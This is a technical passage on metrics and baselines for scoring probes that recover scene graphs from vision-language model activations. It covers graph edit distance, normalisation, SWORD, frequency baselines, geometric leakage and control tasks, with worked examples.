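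A researcher can check a lenient metric before using it on a probe by scoring damaged copies of the true graph, as Yang and colleagues did with wrong object labels. The damage should include replacing predicates with their opposites, exchanging subjects and objects, and swapping colours between objects. If one of these changes hardly lowers the score, the metric cannot show whether a probe recovers that part of the graph.

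## Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance (GED) is the lowest total cost of edits that turn one graph into another. Alberto Sanfeliu and King-Sun Fu formalised it in 1983. GED covers every node, label and edge, including attributes and objects without relations, which triplet scores ignore.

The possible edits are inserting, deleting or relabelling a node, and inserting, deleting or relabelling an edge. *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023) defines an edit path as a sequence of edits $e_1,\dots,e_k$ that turns a graph $G$ into a copy of a graph $H$. If each edit has a non-negative cost $c(e)$ and $\Upsilon(G,H)$ is the set of all edit paths, then

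$$\mathrm{GED}(G,H)=\min_{(e_1,\dots,e_k)\in\Upsilon(G,H)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}c(e_i)$$

In practice, computing GED means searching over alignments, each of which pairs some recovered objects with true objects and leaves the rest unpaired. The alignment determines the edits, which consist of relabeling paired objects whose labels differ, deleting unpaired recovered objects, inserting unpaired true ones, and correcting the edges. If every edit counts as 1, GED is the smallest number of edits that any alignment requires.

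### Free and fixed alignment

In the tabletop example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves a recovered graph with four objects and five relations. The true graph has four objects and six relations. Suppose every edit costs 1, each predicate is a separate edge, and class and colour form one label, so that changing "green book" to "blue book" is a single edit. The distance then depends on whether the search may choose the alignment or has to keep the object matching, which leaves cup2 and the lamp unmatched:

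| Difference | Free alignment | Fixed matching |
|---|---|---|
| the book is green | relabel: 1 | relabel: 1 |
| cup2 is spurious, the lamp is missing | relabel cup2 as the lamp: 1 | delete cup2, insert the lamp: 2 |
| "cup2 on table", "lamp on table" | already equal: 0 | delete one, insert the other: 2 |
| "book left of lamp" is missing | insert: 1 | insert: 1 |
| **total** | **3** | **6** |

The edit distance is at least 3 because two of the recovered labels, the second "red cup" and "green book", have no counterpart in the true graph, and the true graph has one more edge than the recovered graph.

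Free alignment counts a spurious object and a missed one as a single naming error. With unit costs this always happens when both graphs have an object left over, because a relabelling costs 1 while a deletion and an insertion cost 2. Pairing the two objects can also avoid edge edits, as it does here. Deleting cup2 and inserting the lamp would cost less only if relabelling cup2 as the lamp cost more than 4. If class and colour were separate labels, the relabelling would cost 2 and the distance under free alignment would be 4.

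If the probe provides locations, the fixed distance is more accurate. In this example, cup2 overlaps the real cup, and the probe found nothing where the lamp stands. Free alignment suits graphs without locations. If a researcher can compute both distances, the difference between them (3 in this example) shows how much of the apparent agreement comes from pairing unrelated objects.

### Exact search and the bipartite approximation

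Computing GED is NP-hard. According to *A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance* (2015), approximating it is APX-hard, so no efficient method is expected to get arbitrarily close to the true value in every case. *Graph edit distance* (2015) concludes that exact computation takes a reasonable time only for small graphs.

Many scenes are small enough to compute graph edit distance exactly. With unit costs, a solver only needs to check alignments that pair as many objects as possible. The tabletop scene has 24 of these, the same number as for Smatch. The solver can also skip many alignments by abandoning any partial one whose cost already exceeds that of the best complete alignment found so far.

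For larger graphs, the usual shortcut is bipartite matching, which *Learning Graph Edit Distance by Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes under the name assignment edit distance. It has three steps:

1. Fill a matrix with the cost of turning each recovered object into each true one, and add the costs of deleting or inserting each object.
2. Find the cheapest assignment, for example with the Hungarian algorithm, in time proportional to the cube of the total number of objects.
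3. Work out the edits that this assignment requires and add up their costs.

The result is the cost of a valid edit path, so it can be too high but never too low.

The costs in the matrix should include edges. *Graph edit distance* describes an early version by Justice and Hero that chooses the assignment from the node labels alone. In the tabletop example, the cup and cup2 are both labelled "red cup", so this version may pair cup2 with the true cup and the cup with the lamp. That assignment takes seven edits instead of three, because it attaches the relations between the cup and the book to the lamp.

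Later versions add the cost of changing each object's own edges. Turning the recovered cup into the true cup then costs 0 and turning cup2 into the lamp costs 2, while the opposite pairing costs 6, so the algorithm now finds the best alignment. The matrix entries for this alignment sum to 4, but the actual edit path costs 3, because the entries count the missing edge "book left of lamp" once at each end.

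The algorithm can still make errors because it computes each entry without knowing how the neighbouring objects are aligned. Suppose a scene has two identical tables with an identical cup on each, and the probe recovers it perfectly. Either recovered cup matches either true cup without edits, and so do the tables. The algorithm may therefore keep the cups in order but swap the tables, which requires deleting two "on" edges and inserting two. It would then report a distance of 4 for a perfect recovery. This error is most likely in scenes with many similar objects.

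A lower bound shows how large the error could be. Justice and Hero compute one by letting the alignment variables take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. If the lower and upper bounds agree, they equal the exact distance.

### Edit costs

Edit costs determine how much each kind of error counts, and changing them can reverse which of two graphs scores better. In *Graph Edit Distance Reward*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a system that edits an image's scene graph according to an instruction, such as removing a certain cube, and then retrieves the image whose graph is closest to the edited one. For their synthetic CRIR dataset, they set the cost of inserting or deleting an object to 1, changing an attribute to 1/4, and changing a relation to 1/16.

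Suppose one probe gets only two colours wrong in the tabletop scene, and another gets only three predicates wrong. With unit costs, the distances are 2 and 3, so the first probe scores better. With the costs of Chen and colleagues, they are 0.50 and 0.19, so the second scores better. Under those costs, getting all six predicates wrong would still give a smaller distance than getting two colours wrong.

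These costs suited the retrieval task. Chen and colleagues treated them as settings to tune and used 1 minus the distance as the training reward. The system then ranked the right image first for 98.4% of queries, compared with 95.4% when only an exactly matching graph earned a reward. Partial credit helped training, but the result does not show that a relation matters a sixteenth as much as an object. A study of whether a model represents relations needs costs high enough for relation errors to noticeably affect the score, and the researcher has to set them before seeing the results.

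### Normalisation

A raw distance of 6 is large for a scene with three objects but small for one with thirty, so researchers often divide the distance by graph size, counted as nodes plus edges. The true tabletop graph has a size of 10, and the recovered graph has a size of 9. Dividing the distance of 6 by the true graph's size gives 0.60, and dividing it by the sum of both sizes gives 0.32.

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, divide by the larger of the two sizes. They compare graphs of reasoning steps, use unit costs and define the similarity of a predicted graph $p$ and a correct graph $g$ as

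$$1-\frac{\mathrm{GED}(p,g)}{\max(|N_p|+|E_p|,\ |N_g|+|E_g|)}$$

where $N$ and $E$ are a graph's nodes and edges.

The denominator can decide which recovery looks better. Suppose one probe recovers the cup, the book and the table with the right colours and three of their relations, but misses the lamp and "cup next to book". Inserting the lamp and the three missing relations takes four edits. Another probe recovers the whole true graph and adds five false relations:

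| Recovery | Size | Edits | Edits / true size | Edits / larger size | Edits / sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incomplete | 6 | 4 | .40 | .40 | .25 |
| complete, with five extras | 15 | 5 | .50 | .33 | .20 |

Dividing by the true size favours the incomplete recovery. The other two denominators grow with extra relations, so they favour the complete recovery.

If the only edits are insertions and deletions, each with a cost of 1, the distance is $FP+FN$, counted over objects and relations together. The sum of the two graphs' sizes is $2TP+FP+FN$, so dividing the distance by this sum gives a normalised distance of $1-F_1$.

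Dividing by the sum also keeps the score between 0 and 1, since the distance is never more than the number of edits needed to delete one graph and insert the other. Dividing by the true size can give scores above 1. A recovery with eleven false relations would score 1.1, worse than the 1.0 for an empty graph. Dividing by the larger size can also put the score outside this range, although Ribeiro and colleagues give the range of their similarity as 0 to 1. Suppose the recovered graph has edges from one node to three others, the true graph is a chain of four nodes, and no labels agree. The distance is 8 and the larger size is 7, so the similarity is negative.

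### Disagreement with triplet recall

GED counts a wrong object label once, while triplet recall counts it in every relation of that object. The two metrics can therefore rank two probes in opposite orders, even if neither probe adds any objects or relations. For example, one probe might recover the tabletop perfectly except that it calls the table a desk, while another gets every object right but misses both relations of the lamp.

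| Error | Triplet recall | SGGen+ | GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| table labelled "desk" | 3/6 | 12/16 | 1 |
| two relations missing | 4/6 | 12/16 | 2 |

The second probe has higher recall, but the first has lower distance. SGGen+, which adds up correct objects, predicates and triplets, gives them the same score. GED gives the more useful ranking for testing whether the activations encode the arrangement of the scene, since the first probe recovered every relation. For someone looking up facts about the table in the graph, recall better reflects the user's experience, because the wrong label affects all three facts.

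Unlike recall, GED also penalises every extra triplet that an alignment can't match to one in the reference graph. For photographs, this means that GED, like precision, penalises a probe for recovering true relations that annotators left out.

### Hard, soft and representation edit distance

Voas, Mooney and Harwath (2024), in *Multimodal Contextualized Semantic Parsing from Speech*, tried to reduce this penalty. They trained a parser that takes an image, a partial scene graph and a spoken description, and outputs the objects, attributes and relations to add to the graph. The graphs come from Visual Genome. A language model wrote the descriptions, and a speech synthesiser read them out.

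This graph edit distance adds 1 for each missing or extra object or relation and 0.25 for each incorrect attribute. The hard version penalises both omissions and extras, while the soft version penalises only omissions, as recall does. Both require exact labels, so "snow board" does not match "snowboard", and the hard version counts that mismatch twice, once as an omission and once as an extra.

Representation edit distance (RED) relaxes the label comparison. It has four steps:

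1. Combine each object with its attributes into a phrase, such as "vibrant blue table".
2. Measure how dissimilar the phrases are with a language model trained on sentence similarity.
3. Search exhaustively for the best pairing of the new objects and relations, and count anything unpaired as completely dissimilar.
4. Divide by the distance between the starting graph and the correct final graph.

A parser that adds nothing therefore scores exactly 1, and a perfect parser scores 0. Voas and colleagues tested two ways of feeding sound and images into the language model: a learned module called GMADS and simple averaging. These are the results with light background noise, where lower is better:

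| Version | Hard GED | Soft GED | Hard RED | Soft RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMADS | 1.81 | .86 | 1.41 | .38 |
| averaging | 1.51 | .86 | .94 | .36 |
| averaging, transcript without audio features | 1.43 | .91 | .80 | .39 |

Voas and colleagues take a soft RED below 0.4 to mean that the model successfully added over 60% of the information. But the GMADS version has a hard RED of 1.41, so by that measure it leaves the graph further from the correct one than if it had added nothing. Removing the audio features from the averaging version improves both hard scores and worsens both soft ones, so which of these two versions is better depends on whether extras count as errors.

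Some of the extra objects and relations that the parser adds are correct. In one example, the parser added everything it should have, for a soft RED of 0.0, but it also added three objects and a relation, so the hard RED was 6.73. One of the objects was a runway that appears in both the photograph and the description. The other two duplicated objects in the graph, although the photograph does contain more than one of each. The score is also high because the denominator is small. An average update adds only 1.27 objects and 0.60 relations, so a few extras can easily outnumber them.

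Voas and colleagues also cleaned and extended the graphs of 50 scenes by hand. On these scenes, the GMADS version's hard RED fell to 0.74 with synthetic speech, while its soft RED rose to 0.50. More complete graphs would lower the hard score because extras would then count as correct additions. But the new descriptions also add more information at each step, which raises the denominator, so the two effects are hard to separate.

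RED adds little when a probe's label list contains no synonyms. Like other scores based on word similarity, it may give partial credit for opposite predicates.

### Graphs parsed from a model's answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply GED to vision-language models' written answers in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*. One model questions another about an image over several turns. A language model extracts objects, attributes and relations from the answers and merges them into a graph, which a grader compares with the true graph. In a check on 50 answers, the extraction step found 210 correct triplets, added 21 incorrect ones and missed 29, for an F1 of 0.89.

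The paper does not list numerical edit costs, and the distances are not normalised. These are the results for five models on photographs from the COCO dataset:

| Model | GED | True objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 34.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 69.0 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130.8 | 35.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 144.3 | 31.0% |

InternVL2-8B has a lower distance than GPT-5.4 mini even though its output includes far fewer of the true objects. As with the incomplete recovery above, the raw distance can be lower for a model that outputs less.

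The same effect complicates the comparison between types of questioning. The distance, averaged over three models on Visual Genome, was 160 after a conversation and 88 after a caption request. Models mentioned 53% of the true objects in conversation and 27% in captions, so the higher distance probably comes from additional content. Li and colleagues attribute it to hallucination, but some of that content may be true and unlabelled.

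To separate the two kinds of error, they define variants based on $G^\cap$, the part that the predicted graph $\hat G$ and the true graph $G^*$ share:

$$\mathrm{GED}_{hal}=\mathrm{GED}(G^\cap,\hat G),\qquad \mathrm{GED}_{cov}=\mathrm{GED}(G^\cap,\hat G\cup G^*)$$

With unit costs, the first is the number of extra elements. The second counts both extra and missing elements, so subtracting the first from it gives the number of missing elements. A probe study could report the numbers of extra and missing elements separately instead of one total.

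Li and colleagues compared $\mathrm{GED}_{hal}$ with the number of hallucinations that people marked in the answers. For four models, tested on 50 images each, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.33. These correlations were weak, though more consistent than those of the other automatic graders. With 50 images, a correlation below about 0.28 does not differ significantly from zero. Longer answers tend to raise both counts, so length may explain part of the agreement.

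### Distances for probabilities with a fixed correspondence

Two distances from 2026 avoid the search over alignments. Both come from work on 3D scene graphs, where a trained system receives the separate objects in a scanned room and predicts their classes and relations. Each object in the predicted graph therefore has a known match in the true graph. The distances compare the system's probabilities without applying a threshold.

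#### SWORD

Jun, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, start with a cost $d$ between 0 and 1 for confusing one label with another. They derive it from the training graphs, where two classes are close if they have similar neighbours and relations. The distance between two probability distributions is then the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the lowest cost of moving probability from one to the other. If the true class $y$ is certain, this is the expected cost of the predicted class:

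$$W_1=\sum_c p(c)\,d(c,y)$$

Suppose a probe labels a table as "table" with probability 0.7, "desk" with probability 0.2 and "lamp" with probability 0.1, and the corresponding edit costs are 0, 0.2 and 0.9. The distance for this object is $0.04+0.09=0.13$, even though the most probable label is correct.

Relations work in the same way, with an additional label for "no relation" at a cost of 1 from every predicate. For $n$ objects with class probabilities $p_i$ and $m$ ordered pairs with predicate probabilities $q_{ij}$, SWORD is

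$$D=\frac{\sum_i W_1(p_i,p_i^*)+\beta\sum_{(i,j)}W_1(q_{ij},q_{ij}^*)}{n+\beta m}$$

where the stars mark the true graph. $\beta$ is 1 if each pair has a single label. If a pair can have several predicates, $\beta$ is the number of predicates $|P|$, and each predicate's probability counts as $1/|P|$ of the pair's total.

If all probabilities are 0 or 1 and every confusion has a penalty of 1, the numerator counts wrong objects and wrong propositions. It is then an edit distance with a fixed alignment and no missing or spurious objects. However, the denominator includes every possible proposition, so for the tabletop it is 52 (four objects and 48 propositions). A probe that gets all objects right but finds no relations would score 6/52, or 0.12. On an average Visual Genome image with all pairs included, it would score about 0.001. As with accuracy over all propositions, the value can be low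 even when the probe fails completely on relations.

Jun and colleagues prove that SWORD is a metric in the mathematical sense, so it is zero only if all the probabilities agree. The proof does not show that the costs reflect meaning. For example, "left of" and "right of" connect similar objects in many scenes, so the training graphs may place them close together.

The evidence for SWORD comes from its use in training. Jun and colleagues replaced the loss of an existing generator, OCRL, with one based on SWORD. When the generator was given the objects but not their classes, recall@50 rose from 37.7% to 39.0% and mean recall@50 from 37.7% to 39.7%. These gains show that SWORD is a useful training signal, but they do not test it as an evaluation metric, because both recall scores still require exact labels.

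#### The contextual Hellinger metric

Jun, Choi and Kang (2026), in *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry*, compare whole triplets. They represent each label as a distribution over the contexts in which it occurs in the training graphs, plus an entry for the label itself. An object's predicted class probabilities then give a weighted mixture of these distributions. The overlap of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

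$$BC(P,Q)=\sum_\omega\sqrt{P(\omega)\,Q(\omega)}$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The squared Hellinger distance is $1-BC$. For a triplet, the overlaps of subject, predicate and object multiply, and the first part of the metric averages over all $m$ ordered pairs:

$$D_{align}^2=\frac1m\sum_{a}\left(1-BC_{subj}\,BC_{pred}\,BC_{obj}\right)$$

If each of the three overlaps is 0.9, the triplet's distance is $1-0.9^3$, or 0.27.

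Because of the product, a wrong object label affects every pair that includes the object. The tabletop has 12 ordered pairs, and six of them include the table. If "table" and "desk" had no overlap, calling the table a desk would give an average error of 6/12, while missing both of the lamp's relations would give 2/12. Triplet recall ranks the two probes in the same order, whereas SWORD ranks them as GED does. If the overlap of "table" and "desk" is above 2/3, the wrong label becomes the smaller error.

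A second part, $D_{geom}^2$, compares how similar the triplets within each graph are to one another. If "cup on table" and "book on table" are similar in the true graph, they should be about equally similar in the predicted one. The full distance is $\sqrt{D_{align}^2+D_{geom}^2}$. Jun and colleagues prove that it is a metric if the graphs share their objects and pairs, all ordered pairs count, and each label has its own entry. They also train with this distance and report that doing so improved 3D scenes generated from the predicted graphs.

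#### Probes that meet the assumption

A probe meets the fixed-correspondence assumption if the researcher provides the objects, whether through known token positions, true masks, or a separate probe for each named object in a fixed vocabulary. If the probe also outputs a probability for every label, as softmax and sigmoid probes do, SWORD or the Hellinger metric can score it without a threshold.

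The tabletop probe does not meet the assumption because it had to find its own objects. Neither distance has a term for the missing lamp or for cup2. A researcher could match the objects by location first and give unmatched objects a "no object" label. But if the researcher chose the matching that minimises the distance, they would again have to search over alignments, and pairing cup2 with the lamp would again earn credit.

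Scoring probabilities also makes the result depend on the probe's confidence. Suppose the activations leave a 60% chance that an object is a table and a 40% chance that it is a desk, and confusing the two has an edit cost of 1. A probe that reports these probabilities has an expected SWORD distance of $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$ for that object, while a probe that always reports "table" with certainty has an expected distance of 0.40. SWORD therefore rewards overconfidence, and a less regularised probe could score better on the same activations. The squared Hellinger distance also rewards overconfidence, but less. For a single object whose two possible labels have no overlap, its expected value is lowest when the probe assigns "table" a probability of about 69%. Comparing two layers with either distance requires the same probe design and regularisation for both.

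## Baselines and controls for a recovery score

A probe that recovers "cup on table" may have decoded the relation from the activations, inferred it from the positions of the two objects, or decoded only the labels "cup" and "table" and relied on having learned from its training scenes that cups usually stand on tables. Every metric so far scores all three cases the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to score simpler predictors under the same rules, such as one given only the labels.

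### The frequency baseline

The standard label-only baseline comes from Zellers and colleagues. It predicts the predicate that most often links the two object classes in the training graphs. Averaged over their evaluation settings, its recall was 1.4 points higher than that of the best earlier trained scene graph generator, even after they rebuilt that generator with their own object detector. Their MotifNet model scored another 2.9 points higher.

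The baseline does so well because over 90% of the labelled relations are geometric or possessive, and the object classes often make them obvious. Clothes, for example, are almost always linked to other objects by possessive predicates such as "wearing". Knowing the predicate, however, helps little in predicting the objects.

MotifNet also has the label statistics built in. It computes the probabilities of the predicates for objects $i$ and $j$ as

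$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_r\,g_{ij}+w_{o_i,o_j})$$

where $g_{ij}$ comes from the image and its context, while $w_{o_i,o_j}$ depends only on the two labels. A high recall could come from either term.

A probe on a frozen model can learn the same statistics if the activations encode the object classes, but how much it can learn depends on its form. A linear probe on the concatenated object vectors $c_A$ and $c_B$ scores a predicate as $w_1^\top c_A+w_2^\top c_B+b$, so the subject and the object contribute separately. It can learn that cups tend to be on things and that tables tend to have things on them, but it cannot learn an arbitrary score for each pair of classes, as a network with a hidden layer can. It is therefore worth training the same kind of probe on the class labels alone, coded as one-hot vectors, as a second label baseline. Its score is what the probe could have achieved without any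 other information from the activations.

The problem remains when recall is averaged over predicates. In Knyazev and colleagues' unconstrained PredCls results, the frequency baseline has a mean recall of 22.1% at K = 50, slightly above the 20.6% for Xu and colleagues' generator.

### Triplets unseen in training

A partial remedy is to compute recall only on test triplets whose combination of subject class, predicate and object class never occurs in the training set, although each class and predicate does. This score is called zero-shot recall. "Cup on surfboard" could be such a triplet. The frequency baseline should score close to zero, because it has never counted the right answer for the pair. Knyazev and colleagues report these PredCls scores without the graph constraint, in percent:

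| System | R@50, all triplets | R@50, unseen triplets |
|---|---|---|
| label frequencies | 69.8 | 0.3 |
| generator of Xu and colleagues | 74.8 | 23.3 |
| Motifs | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| Motifs, new loss | 82.0 | 16.7 |
| Motifs, new loss, no label-pair term | 82.5 | 26.6 |

Motifs beats the generator of Xu and colleagues by almost six points on all triplets but recovers only half as many unseen triplets. The new loss, which gives more weight to the labelled relations in large graphs, helps somewhat. Removing the label-pair term as well adds ten points on unseen triplets without lowering the score on all triplets, so ordinary recall did not reveal the harm this term was doing.

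Zero-shot recall still leaves room for guessing from labels. If cups are usually "on" something and surfboards usually have something "on" them, "cup on surfboard" is a good guess even for a reader that has never met the combination. The label baseline of Yu and colleagues did find some unseen triplets. A suitable baseline scores each predicate $p$ for subject class $s$ and object class $o$ by

$$\frac{P(p\mid s)\,P(p\mid o)}{P(p)}$$

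which is proportional to the predicate's probability if, given the predicate, the two classes are independent.

Box positions can also reveal the relation between two objects. On GQA, the more densely labelled version of Visual Genome, the generator of Xu and colleagues recovers 34.9% of the unseen triplets. When "to the left of" and "to the right of" are removed from the dataset, it recovers only 21.7%, although its recall on all triplets barely changes (it falls from 59.7% to 58.1%). This is probably because left and right are easy to read from the boxes whatever the objects are, although removing the two predicates also changes the training data.

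A more thorough remedy in generated scenes is to combine every pair of classes with every predicate equally often, which reduces the frequency baseline to chance.

### Geometric leakage

"Left of" is true of A and B if $x_A<x_B$, where $x$ is horizontal position. If the activations encode $x$ linearly, the difference between the two objects' activations, $c_A-c_B$, contains $x_A-x_B$, and a linear probe can read "left of" from it perfectly. The probe does the comparison, so the model need not have compared the two objects. The model may not have computed the positions either. Researchers usually average the activations over the tokens inside each object's mask, and many models add a position code to every token at the input, so the average of those codes already shows where the mask is.

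Many relations that involve depth can also be guessed from simple cues in the image plane. For each relation in *CueClash*, Dan names one such cue, for example comparing heights in pixels to decide which object is taller. When objects are placed at random, the cues for "taller", "touching", "between" and "fits through the gap" agree with the truth for 82–99% of the candidate statements. A probe could therefore score very well on ordinary rendered scenes without any information about their three-dimensional layout.

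Dan measured the leakage in Qwen3-VL-4B. A linear probe (ridge regression) predicted each object's relative depth from the average hidden state of the image tokens in its mask, for 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes. For comparison, other readers used exact measurements of the picture, such as each object's box, visible area and lowest point, instead of the model's hidden states. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in depth within a scene that a reader explains. The last column gives the share of 600 true-or-false statements about the scenes that a program labels correctly using the recovered layout.

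| Reader | Depth $R^2$ | Statements right |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe on hidden states, layer 16 | 0.93 | 80.2% |
| same probe on the object's 2-D measurements | 0.87 | 87.8% |
| same probe on the visible boxes only | 0.86 | 79.5% |
| boosted trees on all objects' 2-D measurements | 0.95 | – |

The baselines make the probe's score of 0.93 on the hidden states weaker evidence of a depth representation. The same probe scores 0.87 on measurements, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit nonlinear patterns, score slightly above 0.93 on them. So the probe's higher score on the hidden states does not show that the model adds information about depth, though it is consistent with the hidden states encoding depth in a form closer to linear. The probe already reaches 0.86 on the vision encoder's output, before any layer of the language model has processed it.

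The better linear reader also differs between the two columns. The hidden states give better depths, but the measurements give better relations, perhaps because the measurements locate objects slightly more accurately from side to side ($R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.94). A researcher therefore needs a baseline on the same metric they report.

The benchmark controls for leakage by balancing its statements so that the named cue is right exactly half the time. This removes one cue but may leave others. For "between", the cue uses the centres of the visible regions. Among statements on which that cue is wrong, a reader that instead uses each object's lowest visible point still solves 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones.

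### Controls and what each rules out

| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | replaces the trained weights with random ones | architecture, masks and token positions are enough |
| shuffled labels | permutes the training labels across examples | selection or a leak between training and test data inflates the score |
| control task | gives each pair of classes one fixed random predicate | the probe memorises pairs |
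| input-only probe | replaces activations with labels or measurements | the input is just as easy to read |
| probe of another size | adds or removes hidden units | the probe computes the relation itself |

An untrained model can score surprisingly well, as the randomly initialised model in the BART and T5 study did on Alchemy. If a trained model scores higher, that shows training improved recovery, but not that the model learned to represent relations, since it may only preserve positions and labels more cleanly.

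In a language model, the order of processing can provide a similar control without extra work. Dan also probed the last token of each object's name in the statement. The probe's $R^2$ for depth is 0.00 at the input layer, as expected, because no information from the image has reached the token yet. It rises to 0.88 by layer 20. The input-layer score rules out that the words themselves reveal the depth.

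Training on shuffled labels tests the whole procedure. Dan trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a statement is true, and the probe at the best layer was right on 71.2% of the statements with a misleading cue. With shuffled training labels, accuracy on these statements averaged 49.6% over 20 runs and reached 55.8% in the best run, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the probe's score. But when "closer" is left out, the probe is right on 65.8% of these statements and boosted trees on the 2-D measurements are right on 65.2%, which shows that the probe reads no more from the model than a simple classifier can get from the picture.

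Unlike shuffled labels, the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 keep the same random assignment in training and testing. For a scene graph, the researcher could randomly assign "left of" to every (cup, table) pair and "on" to every (book, table) pair, regardless of the scene. A probe can get these right on new scenes only by recognising the classes and remembering the assignment. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe could have memorised the real labels too, but does not prove that it did. For example, memorising pairs would not help with the real task if the same pair of classes occurs with different predicates, as in balanced generated scenes.

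Probe size matters for the same reason. The linear probe on concatenated vectors cannot memorise an arbitrary table of pairs, so it tends to be more selective than a network. The amount of training data is also informative. In *CueClash*, the answer-token probe's lead over the model's own answers grew from 3 points with 240 training statements to 15 with 960, and had not levelled off. A probe that merely picked up a ready-made answer would probably need fewer examples, so this probe may have learned some of the relation during training.

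#### GraphPilot's relational probes

An example with probes of several sizes comes from Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025), in *GraphPilot*. They fine-tuned driving models that take camera images and spoken-style instructions, and added a written scene graph of the surrounding traffic to the prompt during training. At test time they left the graph out. They then trained probes on the hidden states of one model, LMDrive, to predict which of 11 relations were present. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on present and absent cases, so guessing gives 50%:

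| Probe | Fine-tuned without graphs | Fine-tuned with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 77.2 | 77.8–78.2 |
| network, 128 hidden units | 77.7 | 78.8–80.3 |
| network, 256 hidden units | 77.1 | 79.3–79.8 |

The ranges cover three text formats for the graph. Training with graphs made the relations slightly easier to decode in every case. The gain was larger for the network probes, which suggests that part of the added information is not in linear form. A larger probe gains almost nothing on the model trained without graphs, so probe size alone does not explain the difference.

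The score of about 77% is harder to interpret than the gain, because the probes predict whether a relation is present, apparently without having to identify the two vehicles. A relation such as "near to" is more likely to be present in heavy traffic, so a baseline given only the number of vehicles might do quite well. Fine-tuning changed only the module that passes visual features from LMDrive's frozen vision encoder to its frozen language model. Probing that module's output would show whether the language model contributes anything to the gain.

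### Computing a baseline under the same rules

A baseline should replace only the source of the predicate confidences. The candidate objects, the matching, the value of K and the graph constraint stay as they are for the probe. In the tabletop example, suppose the training scenes give these frequencies:

| Pair of classes | Most frequent predicate | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| cup, table | on | .80 |
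| lamp, table | on | .75 |
| book, table | on | .70 |
| cup, book | next to | .50 |
| book, cup | next to | .45 |

The baseline receives the probe's recovered objects, so it has two cups and no lamp. Its five most confident triplets are "cup on table", "cup2 on table", "book on table", "cup next to book" and "cup2 next to book". Three are true, for a recall of 3/6. The probe's unconstrained R@5 is 4/6. The extra triplet is "cup left of book", which is unlikely given the labels alone.

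If the researcher had given the baseline the true objects, it would also have found "lamp on table" and reached 4/6. The probe would then seem to add nothing, although the baseline found the extra triplet because it was given better objects. Comparing an unconstrained score with a constrained baseline has the opposite effect and overstates the gain. MotifNet's unconstrained R@50 of 81.1% is 21 points above the constrained frequency baseline, but only about 10 points above the unconstrained one.

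The other baselines follow the same pattern:

- For geometry, train the same probe on the positions and sizes of the recovered objects.
- For an untrained model, extract new activations and retrain the predicate probe, but keep the objects found with the trained model. Otherwise the score may collapse because the untrained model finds no objects.
- For shuffled labels, repeat every choice made for the real probe, including the layer and the threshold.

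Random guessing has to follow the same rules too, because its recall depends on K and on the constraint.

### The share of the available margin

A recall of 65% means little if labels alone give 60%. One way to put the two in a single number is the share of the available margin that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}$$

It is 0 if the probe only equals the baseline and 1 if it reaches the highest possible score. For the trained generators in PredCls on Visual Genome, the ceiling is about 95% with the graph constraint and close to 100% without it. With label frequencies as the baseline, the R@50 scores of Zellers and colleagues give:

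| Generator | Share with the constraint | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, rebuilt | −2% | 14% |
| MotifNet | 15% | 34% |

MotifNet's 65.2% thus shrinks to about a seventh of what labels leave open.

A recovery score can be the share of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score that the probe closes, but this share is only as reliable as the baseline. $R^2$ is already a score of this kind, and its baseline is to predict the average depth every time. If the baseline is instead the linear reader of 2-D measurements in *CueClash*, the hidden states recover $(0.93-0.87)/(1-0.87)$, or 46% of the gap. With boosted trees as the baseline, the share is −40%. Both figures are valid, but the first tests whether the hidden states make depth easier for a linear probe to read, and the second tests whether they contain more information about depth than the 2-D measurements do.

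The share of the margin that a probe recovers also depends on the choice of ceiling. In the tabletop example, the missing lamp limits the probe to 4/6, the value of R@∞. With 4/6 as the ceiling, the probe recovers the whole margin, since $(4/6-3/6)/(4/6-3/6)=1$. With a perfect score as the ceiling, it recovers a third. With the graph constraint, the probe, the baseline and the ceiling are all 3/6, so the margin is zero and the share is undefined. A small positive margin makes the share unstable. If the baseline is 90% and the ceiling is 95%, one point of recall changes the share by 20 percentage points.

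The share can also be zero even when the probe recovers relations that the baseline misses. Suppose the probe and the label baseline each find 60 of 100 true triplets, but only 40 triplets appear in both sets. The probe then adds 20 triplets to what the labels provide. The researcher can count these triplets directly, or train one probe on labels and activations together and compare it with a probe trained on labels alone. Researchers should always report the raw score, the baseline and the ceiling with the share, because readers can calculate the share from them but not the reverse.

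### Decodable and used

Even when a probe beats every baseline, the model may not use the decoded relation. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* looks for such cases in diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers 53.9% of questions about which way an arrow points and 55.9% of questions about whether a path connects two nodes, where chance is 50%. It names a node's colour correctly in 95.5% of cases. Linear probes on the hidden states still decode both arrow direction and paths above chance, although only slightly for paths. On flowcharts, the model scores exactly 50.0% on both questions, as it would if it always gave the same answer, while the probes again exceed chance.

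The study's "no answer" option is a control. In pilot runs, probes for the colour of node A scored 100% on some image patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not the node was A. Adding training diagrams that lack node A, with "no answer" as the correct output, removed this shortcut.

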